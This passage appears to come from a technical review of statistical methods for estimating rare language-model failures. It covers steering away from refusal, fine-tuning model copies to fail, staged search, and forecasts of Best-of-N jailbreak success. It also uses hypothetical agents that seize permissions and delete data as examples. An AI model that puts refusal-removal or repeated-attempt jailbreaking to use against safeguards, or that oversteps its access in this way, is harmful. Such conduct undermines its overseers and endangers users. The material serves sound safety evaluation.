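The later methods fix the prompt and let the response vary, so they measure the elicitation probability e(x). In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first sent the same 313 harmful requests repeatedly to five open-weight models, without any jailbreak. When Llama 3.1 8B always output its most probable token, it gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 sampled responses per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74.0%. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

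Some of these failures could be false alarms, since a judge that wrongly flagged one response in 10,000 would flag at least one response to 63% of the requests. Olmo's much lower figure suggests the judge makes fewer mistakes than this on plain refusals, but it may make more on responses that partly comply.

The researchers built a proposal using activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes. They compared each model's average activity on 128 harmful prompts and 128 harmless ones. They used the difference to get a set of candidate directions and chose the one that best controlled refusal. Removing part of the activity along this direction makes the model more likely to comply.

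A strongly steered model may comply in ways the original never would, which makes the weights uneven. Angell and colleagues therefore brought the proposal closer to the original in two ways:

- **Mixing** blends the steered model's probabilities for each token with the original's.
- **Switching** lets the steered model write the first few tokens and the original write the rest. Every token after the switch has a ratio of 1, so only the opening affects the weight.

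Switching works well for refusals because they start early in the response. Mixing ensures that any response the original model can give remains possible, but it doesn't keep the weights small. If the original model makes up half of the mixture at each token, each token's probability ratio is at most 2. These ratios multiply, so the weight of a 100-token response can be as large as 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

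The researchers tuned the steering strength, mixing share and switching point on a tenth of the requests, then used the same settings for all of them. This tuning requires some harmful responses to learn from, so it would not work for a failure so rare that even the steered model never produces it.

With 1,000 responses from the proposal, the estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary responses. Angell and colleagues estimate that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer responses than ordinary sampling, and report that 500 are enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. An ordinary sample of 500 would contain such a failure only 5% of the time. They found similar reductions for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and made-up facts, using 20 questions for each. The reduction was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer.

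The comparison with ordinary sampling provides weak evidence for the rarest failures. If a request's true failure probability is 10⁻⁴, 10,000 responses contain one failure on average, and 37% of the time they contain none. The comparison excluded requests with no failures in the ordinary sample, so at this probability the failure rates estimated from the remaining samples would be about 58% too high on average. The evidence is better at 10⁻³ (0.1%), where ten failures in 10,000 responses give a 95% interval of 0.05% to 0.18%.

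The smallest estimates are too small to check by ordinary sampling. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for the model Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹². For one of 25 rewordings of the same request, it was 1.5 × 10⁻³, about 300 million times higher. The wording may matter that much, but the estimate would also be very small if the proposal missed the most common way of complying. When the researchers sampled ordinary responses to the rewordings with the highest estimates, failures appeared about as often as predicted, which supports those estimates but not the low ones.

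Importance sampling draws responses from the steered model and weights each one by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the steered model. Unlike extrapolating a failure rate from a less safe model, this doesn't depend on a trend continuing. Angell and colleagues tested the method only on single responses from models that don't write out reasoning first. They give formulas for reasoning models and longer conversations, but every extra token multiplies the weight by another ratio.

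### Sampling guided by a score

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, leave the model unchanged and use a progress score, a number that shows how close a run came to failure. If s(y) is the score of response y, their proposal gives it a probability proportional to

P(y) × e^(λs(y)),

where λ controls how strongly the proposal favours high scores. At λ = 0, it is the original model.

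Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, so they use a Markov chain, a random process in which each response depends only on the one before it:

1. Start with a response from the model.
2. Cut it off at a random point and have the model write a new ending.
3. Accept the new response if its score is higher. If the score is lower, accept it with a probability that depends on the drop, and otherwise keep the old response.
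4. Repeat from step 2.

If the new response is the same length as the old one but scores lower, step 3 accepts it with probability e^(λ(s_new − s_old)). With λ = 1, a response that scores 2 points lower has a 14% chance of being accepted. After enough steps, each response appears with approximately its probability under the proposal distribution.

The researchers run chains at several values of λ and pool the results, so that mildly altered samples connect ordinary responses to extreme ones. Calculating the weights requires the constant that makes each distribution sum to 1, and the researchers have to estimate these constants from the same samples. The estimate therefore approaches the true value as the chains get longer but, unlike the basic estimator, is not exactly unbiased. Neighbouring responses in a chain also share their openings, so they provide less information than independent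 runs.

Dorman and colleagues demonstrated the method on TinyStories-8M, a model with about 8 million parameters trained on children's stories. They studied how often its text is very hard to read, and how often its text has an unusually high or low probability. They chose these properties for illustration because measuring them doesn't require a judge or specialist knowledge of safety.

### Training a copy of the model to fail

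Yang and colleagues' method, called Iterative Unalignment, changes the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. This allows more complex changes than steering, because one adjustment can affect every token in a different way depending on the text before it. The method works as follows:

1. Draw 128 responses from a copy of the model.
2. Adjust the copy to raise a search signal, with a penalty for moving its token probabilities away from the original's.
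3. Strengthen the penalty if the importance weights are becoming too uneven, and weaken it if they are more even than necessary.
4. After 300 rounds, stop training, draw fresh responses and apply the estimator.

If the penalty is too weak, the copy ends up failing in only a few ways and the estimate is far too low, but if the penalty is too strong, the copy hardly ever fails.

Many older methods use one score both to define the failure and to guide the search. For example, if failure means a queue longer than 1,000 customers, the length of the queue also shows how close the system came to failing. "The agent deleted important data" is a yes-or-no condition, so it can't guide the search when almost every run gets a "no".

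In theory, the ideal score for an unfinished response is the probability that it will end in failure. But before the first token, that probability is p, which is what the tester is trying to estimate. Yang and colleagues therefore use a separate signal to guide training and keep the yes-or-no failure test for the final count. The signal can be crude, because it affects which responses the copy produces but not which ones count as failures.

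The signal has to be high for every important way of failing. Suppose the failure is an agent that gains extra permissions and then issues a command to delete data. A signal that rewards any delete command also rewards attempts without the permissions. The failure test rejects those runs, so they are wasted, but no failure is left out. If the agent could also destroy data by overwriting it, the same signal would steer the copy away from those failures. They would rarely appear and their weights would be huge, as with the control-panel deletions. The penalty can't fix this, because it only limits how far the copy concentrates on failures where the signal is high.

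In a small experiment, the researchers trained a copy of the model to produce the word "connect" and used it to estimate the probability of other events. The error grew when the event also included responses with other words, and when it required additional words. In preliminary trials of a related method, training a copy to imitate its own highest-scoring responses concentrated it on those responses and led to severe underestimates.

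### How large is the gain?

Yang and colleagues tested their method on 319 events with two models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma 2 (about 2.6 billion). Most events were the appearance of a particular token in a response of 10 to 50 tokens, with probabilities down to about 10⁻⁹. For token events below 10⁻⁷, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the compute used to train the copy.

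The accuracy standard is loose, requiring 95% of repeated estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true value. For 50-token GPT-2 responses and events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, meeting this standard took about 1,100 runs after training, compared with 92 million for plain sampling. Total computing time was about 37 minutes instead of 25 days. With only 128 runs after training, 95% of estimates for the rarest GPT-2 events were typically within a factor of about 15. That accuracy is enough to tell a one-in-a-million failure from a one-in-a-billion failure, but not to check whether a system meets a precise limit.

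The gains were smaller for events that require several words. For three words in a fixed order (probability 1.25 × 10⁻⁶), the method was 35 times as efficient as plain sampling. For the same words in any order (probability 3.7 × 10⁻⁶), it was 11 times as efficient. The copy then has to cover six orders instead of one, which makes the weights harder to control. For common events, training takes more computing time than it saves. At a probability of 0.26%, the method used about 59 times as much computing time as plain sampling.

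The researchers also compared their method with Dorman and colleagues' on five token events in GPT-2 responses of 10 tokens.

| True probability | Share of the trained copy's runs with the token | Iterative Unalignment's estimate | Estimate with Dorman and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 62% | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 17% | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 31% | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
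| 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 35% | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 26% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |

The two methods did equally well on the two most common tokens, but the Markov chains never produced the three rarer ones. A chain that changes only the ending of a response at each step may never reach an isolated group of failures, even when standard checks suggest it has run long enough.

Yang and colleagues were testing a method that competes with their own. They used the same values of λ for every event without tuning them, and Dorman and colleagues designed their method to map the whole range of a score, not to find single tokens. However, Yang and colleagues gave the chains 38% more computing time than their own method needs for training and a 128-run estimate. The results are good evidence that the chains performed poorly in this set-up, but an independent comparison could turn out differently.

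### Events chosen because they can be checked

Measuring a probability of 10⁻⁹ to within 10% by counting would take about 100 billion ordinary runs. Yang and colleagues avoided this by choosing an event whose probability they could estimate another way, the appearance of a particular token in a response. At each step of an ordinary response, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, including those it doesn't pick. Adding up the target token's probabilities until it first appears gives an unbiased estimate of the chance that it appears at all, so every run contributes information about every token. With about a million runs, the standard error for a token with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹ was 0.74%.

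This makes the test of accuracy much stronger than Angell and colleagues' comparison at 10⁻⁴. But a tester interested in single tokens wouldn't need importance sampling, because the reference calculation is precise and requires no training. The method would be useful for failures that have no such calculation, but there is less evidence that it works for them. The search signal in these tests was also unusually good, since the probability of the target token is directly tied to the event. An agent could delete a database with many different commands, and nobody has shown that a signal can cover them all.

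The evidence is also limited in model size and response length. Gemma 2 needed about four times as many runs as GPT-2 for token events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, and the researchers tested it only on 10-token responses. They say they limited size and length because of the compute needed to repeat each estimate many times, which a developer measuring a single failure would not have to do.

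Someone applying the method to a real failure can check the proposal for gaps if red-teamers (people who try to make a model misbehave) have already found examples that the original model can produce from the same prompt. The tester can calculate each example's importance weight without generating it again. If one has a weight thousands of times larger than those in the sample, the proposal has missed a way of failing and the estimate is probably too low. If all the examples have weights similar to those in the sample, the proposal covers the failures the red-teamers found, but it may still miss others.

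## Can a rare failure be reached through intermediate stages?

A staged search starts from the original system and approaches the failure gradually. It keeps the runs that came closest to failing, generates new runs from them, and repeats. Unlike importance sampling, it doesn't need an altered system that already fails often. Statisticians call this method multilevel splitting, and Corso and colleagues trace it to work by Kahn and Harris in 1951. Subset simulation, a closely related method, has been a standard tool in structural engineering for over two decades.

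### Multiplying larger probabilities

Like Dorman and colleagues' method, a staged search needs a progress score for every run. Let s be a run's score, and choose five rising thresholds, L₁ to L₅, where a run that reaches L₅ counts as a failure. A run that reaches one threshold has also reached all the lower ones, so

p = Pr[s ≥ L₁] × Pr[s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁] × … × Pr[s ≥ L₅ | s ≥ L₄].

If each factor is 0.1, p is 10⁻⁵, although no single factor is hard to measure. In practice, the tester lets the data set the thresholds:

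1. Draw N runs from the original system and score them.
2. Set the threshold at the score that the top tenth of the runs reach, and discard the rest.
3. Generate new runs from the survivors until there are N again, all of which must reach the threshold.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the threshold reaches the score that counts as failure.
5. Multiply the shares that survived each stage, using the share that failed for the last one.

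Step 3 has two common methods. If a run depends on a fixed input, such as an image, the tester makes many small random changes to a surviving input and rejects any change that takes the score below the threshold. If a run unfolds over time, the tester copies a survivor up to the moment it passed the threshold and lets the copy continue from there with fresh randomness.

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares the number of runs in staged and plain sampling. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁵, five stages of 20,000 runs total 100,000, while plain sampling needs about 10 million runs for a relative error of 10%.

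To check the smaller figure, suppose the runs are independent. With N runs per stage, the squared relative error of one stage is (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × N), or 9/N, and five stages add up to 45/N. A relative error of 10% would therefore take 4,500 runs per stage. The budget of 20,000 is larger because new runs resemble the survivors they came from and so provide less information.

| Failure probability | Stages | Staged search, 20,000 runs per stage | Plain sampling, 10% error |
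|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3 | 60,000 | 100,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 5 | 100,000 | 10 million |
| 10⁻⁷ | 7 | 140,000 | 1 billion |
| 10⁻⁹ | 9 | 180,000 | 100 billion |

These figures count each new run once. If it takes hundreds of small changes to produce a run that differs enough from its parent, the true figures are hundreds of times higher.

### The score takes the place of depth

A thief may need to try all 100,000 combinations to open a five-digit lock, but needs at most 50 tries if each wheel clicks at its correct digit. The progress score gives the search similar feedback. Like bug depth, it breaks a failure into a few conditions that are each fairly easy to meet. PCT's theorem covers every bug of a given depth, but nothing guarantees in advance that a particular score will lead to the failure.

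Suppose an agent deletes a customer's database in three steps. It obtains administrator permissions in 1% of sessions, connects to the live system in 1% of those, and issues a delete command in 1% of those, so the failure probability is 10⁻⁶. If the score counts the steps completed, a tester can estimate this probability to within 10% using three stages of 29,700 sessions each, while plain sampling needs 100 million sessions. The later stages restart sessions from partway through, so the tester must be able to restore each session's files, accounts and databases to their state at that point.

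Now suppose the agent also destroys data by overwriting it in another 4 × 10⁻⁶ of sessions, without ever seeking extra permissions in those sessions. The first stage has an 11% chance of containing such a session. Later stages start after the agent has obtained permissions, so they never include one. The estimate is then usually a fifth of the true value.

Choosing these steps required knowing how the deletion happens. If the score records only whether the agent deleted important data, all 20,000 runs in the first stage will probably score 0. There is then no tenth closest to failure to keep, and the method reduces to plain sampling. Yang and colleagues explain that a useful score has to distinguish among runs that don't fail, and among unfinished runs.

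The ideal score is again the chance that an unfinished run will end in failure. In *Statistical behavior of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in simple models* (2014), this score kept the scaled variance of the estimates close to one, while the choice of other scores clearly affected it. For a language model, the ideal score g of an unfinished response y is

g(y) = Σᵤ P(u | y) × g(yu),

where u runs over every token the model could write next and yu is the response with that token added. Each term on the right requires the same calculation one token later, so the sum covers every possible ending. For GPT-2, that means about 10⁴⁷ responses of just ten tokens.

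Estimating the chance of failure from a partial run by sampling continuations takes too many samples when failures are rare. If that chance, g, is 10⁻⁴ at some halfway point, measuring it to within 10% takes about a million continuations, and the method needs a score for every run. A tester could train another model to predict g, but Yang and colleagues point out that the training data would contain only about one failure per 1/p ordinary runs, where p is the chance that an ordinary run fails.

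### A poor score usually gives a low estimate

When runs unfold over time, splitting can give an unbiased estimate even with a poor score. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015) proved this for any score and any number of runs in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*. They also showed that a single estimate can be far too low, as with importance sampling.

In their example, a particle moves at random in a landscape with two valleys connected by two channels. It starts near one valley, and the rare event is reaching the other before falling back. The researchers tried three scores and ran the procedure 6 million times with each, using 100 paths per run.

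| Progress score | Average estimate | Average without the 1,000 largest estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the starting valley | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Closeness to the target valley | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Horizontal position | 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.2 × 10⁻¹¹ |

With horizontal position as the score, one repetition in 6,000 accounts for most of the average estimate. A tester who runs the procedure once will almost certainly get one of the other estimates, which average less than a quarter of the value from the best score. The spread of a few repetitions doesn't reveal the problem either, because it also leaves out the rare, huge estimates.

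Bréhier and colleagues recommend comparing estimates from different scores. If their confidence intervals don't overlap, at least one score needs more repetitions. At a lower temperature, where the event was rarer, even 6 million repetitions did not make all three intervals overlap. Overlap is weaker evidence that the estimates are right, since several scores can miss the same way of failing.

Tied scores can cause a different error. If several runs tie at the threshold, the algorithm has to remove all of them. In a simpler example with a true probability of 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, a version that removed only one run at a time gave an average estimate of 1.4 × 10⁻¹², about 86 times too low. This matters for language models because a judge that rates their responses from 1 to 10 will constantly produce ties.

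### Neural networks with a built-in score

A good score is available for some neural network failures. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018), an early application of splitting to neural networks, studied classifiers, which choose the category with the highest output. Its score was the margin by which a wrong category's output exceeded the right one's. This margin changes gradually with the input, and the network fails when the margin rises above zero.

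One test used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification (mathematical proof that covers every permitted input) had shown that 172 of 500 safety properties could be violated and the other 328 could not. Splitting found a violation of each of the 172. Plain sampling missed eight of them, even with 10 billion inputs per property. Splitting typically took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling.

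This is 60 times faster, a much smaller speedup than one would expect from the number of inputs in each stage. Webb and colleagues used 10,000 inputs per stage but made 1,000 small changes to each, so every stage took 10 million evaluations of the network.

The search also needs a stopping rule, because if a property can't be violated, its score never reaches zero. Webb and colleagues stop when the running probability estimate falls below a chosen minimum, and report the probability as zero. This was correct for all 328 properties, but they warn that the method can miss violations rarer than the minimum. They consider it less suitable when an adversary chooses the inputs.

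Parulekar and Liu applied splitting to the single-token failures that Wu and Hilton had studied in small language models. The score is the target token's margin over the most likely other token. Text can't change by tiny amounts, so their method, GA-AMLS, searches over the model's internal activity just before it chooses a token. The method works with 2,000 samples of this activity, each a list of 512 numbers, and makes 900 small changes to each sample at every stage.

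The method requires an estimate of how likely each pattern of activity is. Parulekar and Liu get this estimate by fitting a probability distribution to the activity from 65,536 ordinary inputs. The fit may be wrong in the extremes, where the failures are, and the search may find activity that no actual text would produce. Parulekar and Liu attribute some of their worst underestimates to a poor fit, and they describe the method as a diagnostic, not a way to certify safety.

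For targets with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, Wu and Hilton's importance sampling methods often found no failing input and so estimated the probability as zero. Another of their methods splits the activity from each input into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs. It avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest targets. GA-AMLS was less biased, but its errors varied more from one target to another. The true values are uncertain because a target with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appeared only about four times in the 4.3 billion reference runs.

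### Penalising underestimates

Which of these methods is best depends on how harmful an underestimate is. Parulekar and Liu propose a loss function (a formula that turns an error into a penalty) with an adjustable balance. If q is the true probability and p̂ the estimate, the penalty is

B = ∫ (t − q) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from q to p̂.

The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. A larger exponent α gives more weight to errors near zero. The table shows the penalties when ε is negligible, rescaled to be the same for common and rare events.

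| α | Estimate ten times too low | Estimate ten times too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| 2 | 6.70 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 40.5 | 0.405 |

At α = 1.5, GA-AMLS had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with Wu and Hilton's recombination method on the two-layer model. At α = 2, the recombination method did better because it tends to overestimate. For audits of catastrophic risks, Parulekar and Liu suggest an α between 3 and 6.

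The loss function ranks methods on events whose probabilities are already known. A method that usually overestimates those probabilities can still underestimate the probability of a new failure, so a low loss at α = 3 doesn't guarantee that its estimates are upper bounds.

### Learning a score from known failures

Jailbreaks have no built-in score like a classifier's margin. Wang and colleagues' method, SCARCE, learns one from labelled examples. It converts each run into an embedding and measures how close it is to the embeddings of known failures. One of its scores measures how far the run lies along the line from the centre of the normal examples to the centre of the failures. The tester therefore needs some known failures before the search begins.

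The first test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, where a failure is a small random change to an image that makes a classifier misread it. Testing a million random changes per image gave an average failure rate of 0.403%. The five best scores, chosen using other images, gave averages between 0.402% and 0.403%. An older version of subset simulation gave 0.96%.

SCARCE's average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than the older version's, but Wang and colleagues attribute much of the older version's error to a badly set threshold. A failure that occurs 0.4% of the time is also not rare. SCARCE used between 661,000 and 715,000 queries per image, not far below the million used for the reference. The experiment shows that the estimates can be accurate, but not that the method saves much work or reaches failures that plain sampling can't.

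In the jailbreak study, an attacker model repeatedly rewrote harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B. A run counted as a jailbreak if the judge, Llama-Guard-3-8B, put the probability that the response was unsafe above 0.80. The progress score came from the judge's hidden states, its internal activity as it processes a response.

**The assumed share of attackers.** Jailbreaks were not rare in these conversations, with rates of 5% to 25%. Wang and colleagues made them rare by assuming that only a share η of users are attackers and that other users never cause a jailbreak:

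p ≈ η × (jailbreak rate among attackers).

With η = 0.001 and a jailbreak rate of 10%, p is 10⁻⁴. But a tester can measure that rate to within a tenth of its value with 900 ordinary conversations and then multiply by η. Wang and colleagues calculate their reference values in much the same way, from the observed jailbreak rates. The study therefore doesn't test whether a staged search can find jailbreaks too rare to sample. The result also depends on η, which Wang and colleagues chose. If one user in 100 rather than one in 1,000 is an attacker, p is ten times higher.

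**The calibration step.** A high score doesn't always mean a jailbreak, so the search estimates the chance of a score above some threshold and then corrects it. Precision is the share of high-scoring runs that are jailbreaks, and recall is the share of jailbreaks that score high. The corrected estimate is

Pr[jailbreak] = Pr[high score] × precision / recall.

If 2 runs in 10,000 score high, precision is 60% and recall is 75%, the estimate is 1.6 in 10,000. The formula is exact if precision and recall are correct for the population, but small errors matter when attackers are rare. Suppose 10% of attackers' runs and one in 10,000 ordinary runs score high. If attackers account for one run in 1,000 (η = 0.001), about half of all high scores come from ordinary users. Leaving those scores out of the calibration would double the estimate.

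The best score had a mean error of 2.6% relative to the reference values, across five rounds of the attack and values of η from 0.001 to 0.1. As Wang and colleagues note, this shows close agreement with the sample but does not establish accuracy to within 2.6% of the truth, because the reference values are themselves uncertain by 27.9% on average. They also identified the best score by comparing candidates with these reference values, which a tester facing an unknown failure would not have.

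The error depended heavily on the choice of score. The score with the lowest error on MNIST had a mean error of about 4,000% on jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues propose a way to choose a score without reference values, which is to measure how rarely ordinary runs get failure-like scores. This measure ranked the best score first, but they tested it on only six families of scores.

Calibration didn't carry over to a different type of attack, in which an automated search adds a string of characters to the prompt. With the old precision and recall, the estimate from the best score was 58% of the target value. With precision and recall remeasured on the new attack, its error was 2.9%. Remeasuring them requires labelled examples, which aren't available for an undiscovered attack.

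### What SCARCE's guarantee limits

Wang and colleagues give their method a statistical guarantee that holds even if the tester stops at an early stage. Let P̂ be the estimate after any stage and P the true probability of getting that far. Their Theorem 1 concerns the ratio M = P̂/P, which starts at 1. It assumes that, given the earlier stages, the estimated chance of surviving each stage is on average no higher than the true chance. Under that assumption, M doesn't tend to grow, so Ville's inequality applies, as it does in sequential tests:

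Pr[P̂ ≥ P/δ at any stage] ≤ δ.

With δ = 5%, the estimate stays below 20 times the true value p with at least 95% confidence, so an estimate of 10⁻⁵ supports the claim that p is above 5 × 10⁻⁷. This is a lower bound on the risk, but a safety claim needs an upper bound.

The theorem does not limit how far the estimate can fall below the true probability of failure. A method that always estimated zero would satisfy the assumption, because zero is never higher than the true probability. The appendix calls the reported probability "a statistically valid upper bound", but the proof limits how high the estimate can be, not the true probability.

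The assumption also isn't quite met. At every stage before the last, SCARCE sets the estimated chance of survival to 10%, so the assumption requires the true chance to be at least 10%. But the threshold comes from a sample, and even with independent runs the true chance would fall below 10% about half the time. With 20,000 runs, the estimated and true chances typically differ by about 2% in relative terms, which hardly matters next to a factor of 20. The gap could be much larger if the new runs stay too close to their parents. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the error can go in either direction and rely on their experiments to argue that the assumption holds.

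For runs that unfold over time, Bréhier and colleagues' version gives the same lower bound without this assumption, because its estimate is unbiased for any score, as in importance sampling.

The tester could get an upper bound on p by fixing the thresholds in advance and drawing independent runs at every stage. Suppose 2,000 of 20,000 runs survive each of five stages. The 99% upper bound for each stage is about 0.105, and multiplying the five bounds gives a 95% upper bound on p of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. But only one ordinary run in 10,000 reaches the last stage, so drawing 20,000 independent runs there would take 200 million ordinary runs, 20 times as many as plain sampling needs for the whole estimate. Staged search avoids drawing that many by generating new runs from survivors, but a type of failure missing from the survivors may stay missing in every later stage.

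## Can failure rates be extrapolated from smaller or easier tests?

Importance sampling and staged search both have to produce failures before they can estimate how common failures are. A tester can instead run a smaller or easier test and extrapolate from the results, using fewer attempts per prompt, fewer prompts or a less safe version of the model. The first two approaches depend on how much the failure rate varies between prompts, which an average across prompts doesn't show.

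### Why an average failure rate misleads

Suppose a model responds harmfully to a third of all attempts, averaged over a set of harmful prompts. A tester can put this average into the run-count formula to predict what share of the prompts will produce no failure in 100 attempts each, but only if all the prompts have the same elicitation probability. In that case, the share is (1 − 1/3)¹⁰⁰, or about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸, so every prompt should have produced a failure long before the 100th attempt.

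Suppose a prompt's elicitation probability, θ, follows a Beta distribution (a standard family of distributions for numbers between 0 and 1) with parameters 0.5 and 1. The mean is 1/3, but the share of prompts with θ below any value x is √x. One prompt in ten therefore has θ below 1%, and one in a hundred has θ below 0.01%.

| Attempts per prompt | Prompts without a failure if every θ is 1/3 | Prompts without a failure if θ follows Beta(0.5, 1) |
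|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 27% |
| 100 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 8.8% |
| 1,000 | about 10⁻¹⁷⁶ | 2.8% |
| 10,000 | about 10⁻¹⁷⁶¹ | 0.89% |

The last column follows a simple rule. The density of Beta(0.5, 1) is 1/(2√θ), and (1 − θ)ᴺ is close to e^(−Nθ) when θ is small. Substituting u = Nθ gives the share of prompts without a failure after N attempts:

S(N) = ∫₀¹ (1 − θ)ᴺ × 1/(2√θ) dθ ≈ (1/√N) × ½ ∫₀^∞ e^(−u) u^(−1/2) du = 0.886/√N.

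This is a power law, because S(N) is proportional to N raised to a fixed power, here −0.5. The prompts that survive N attempts are mostly those with θ below about 1/N, which make up a share √(1/N) of all prompts. Halving the number of survivors therefore takes four times as many attempts. If the first parameter of the Beta distribution is b instead of 0.5, S(N) is proportional to N^(−b).

Drawing a new prompt for every run avoids the problem, as it does with repeated scenarios. Applying the average to repeated attempts on the same prompts makes the hard ones look far easier to break than they are.

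### Power laws fitted to repeated attempts

Best-of-N jailbreaking means trying many variations of a harmful request until one works. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, making up to 10,000 attempts at each of 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests for which N attempts produce at least one failure. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, the ASR rose from 41% after 100 attempts to 78% after 10,000.

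The researchers found that the results for many models fitted the formula

−ln(ASR) = a × N^(−b).

When the ASR is close to 100%, −ln(ASR) is almost equal to the share of requests that have not yet caused a failure, so the formula is nearly the same power law as in the Beta example. The two rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet give b ≈ 0.28 and a ≈ 3.2. At a million attempts, the formula would give an ASR of 93%, but nobody ran that test.

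Hughes and colleagues checked shorter forecasts. Using the first 1,000 attempts, they predicted the attack success rate (ASR) for text requests after 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. Their forecasts for image and audio requests after 7,200 attempts had average errors of 6.3 and 2.5 points, respectively. The forecasts were consistently too low for models whose final ASR was high.

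The average can follow a power law even though each request survives N attempts with probability (1 − θ)ᴺ, which falls exponentially. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b at large N if and only if the density of θ near zero is proportional to θ^(b−1). The power law therefore depends on having the right mix of very hard requests. This explains an exception in the 2024 data, where the ASR of Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law allows. Every request had succeeded within the available attempts, so there was no group of extremely hard ones to slow the curve.

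Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast the ASR by fitting a Beta distribution to the number of successes per request. After n attempts on each request, their forecast for a larger number N is

1 − ASR(N) ≈ (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)^b.

In the Beta example, 8.8% of prompts survive 100 attempts, so the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 8.8% × (0.1)^0.5 = 2.8%, which matches the table.

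Tests of the method covered three types of attack, two models and two judges. Forecasts of the attack success rate after 1,000 attempts, based on 100 attempts, had an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method that used each request's observed success rate had an average error of 12.04 points. It did worse because it assigned zero chance of future success to any request with no successes in 100 attempts.

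The exponent also matters when comparing attacks. One attack on GPT-4.1 mini succeeded less often than another on the first attempt but had a higher success rate by the 15th. Feng and colleagues warn that the fitted values describe a particular combination of requests, attack, model and judge, and that using different requests may change all the forecasts.

### An exponent that keeps changing

These forecasts assume that b stays the same as N grows. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes this with a model borrowed from the physics of glass, published in September. The chance that one response to one variation of a request is harmful is

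e^(−a − h/T),

capped at 1, where T is the sampling temperature. The base barrier a belongs to the request. The second barrier, h, belongs to the variation and is drawn at random from an exponential distribution, whose average depends on the request.

Five numbers describe a language model as a whole: the mean and spread of the base barriers, the mean and spread of the requests' susceptibility to variation (on a logarithmic scale), and the correlation between the two. For example, safety training raised the mean base barrier of Qwen 2.5 7B from 0.56 to 2.14. If nothing else had changed, this would have made a harmful response about five times less likely.

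If we sample one response per variation, the ASR depends only on each request's average chance of success per attempt, again called θ. In Biroli's model, the logarithm of θ approximately follows a bell curve. Extremely small values of θ are then rarer than a power law requires, so the hard requests run out sooner and the exponent grows roughly in proportion to ln N.

Under Biroli's formula, fitted to the safety-trained Qwen 2.5 7B, about 37% of requests remain unbroken after 100 attempts, and the exponent at that point is about 0.5. After 10,000 attempts, 3.7% would remain if the exponent stayed at 0.5. Under the formula, the exponent has risen to 1.5 by then, and only about 0.4% remain. A tester who assumed a fixed power law would therefore overestimate the share of unbroken requests by a factor of nine. A rising exponent could also explain why some of the 2024 forecasts were too low.

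Biroli fitted the model to five open-weight language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. For two safety-trained Qwen models, Biroli used 400 harmful requests, fitted the model on up to 100 variations of each, and checked the forecasts against a separate run of 10,000 variations. Forecasts of the share of unbroken requests were typically off by a factor of 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for Feng and colleagues' method. A plain power law was off by a factor of 1.4 to 20, depending on the judge.

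**The hardest request.** A real test has a limited number of requests, and one of them has the lowest θ. Once N is well above 1/θ for that request, it accounts for almost all of the remaining survival probability. With P requests in total, the expected share of unbroken requests is then about

(1 − θ_min)ᴺ / P,

which falls exponentially. Halder and colleagues had reported a change from a power law to an exponential, and Biroli attributes it to this effect. When Biroli repeated the analysis on random subsets of the requests, the change came later in larger subsets. The point where the curve turns exponential is therefore a property of the test set. A larger set would probably contain harder requests and turn later.

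The range over which failures follow a power-law-like trend can depend on the judge. For one Qwen model, the hardest request limited this range to about 100 attempts under the main judge and a predicted 20,000 under a stricter one. In a blind human audit, only 14% of the responses flagged by the main judge were really harmful, compared with 79% for the stricter judge. False alarms set a minimum for the measured θ, so even a request that never really succeeds will eventually appear to succeed. Nguyen and colleagues likewise leave open how many of the extra successes from repeated sampling are real, since some may be incoherent responses that the judge accepts.

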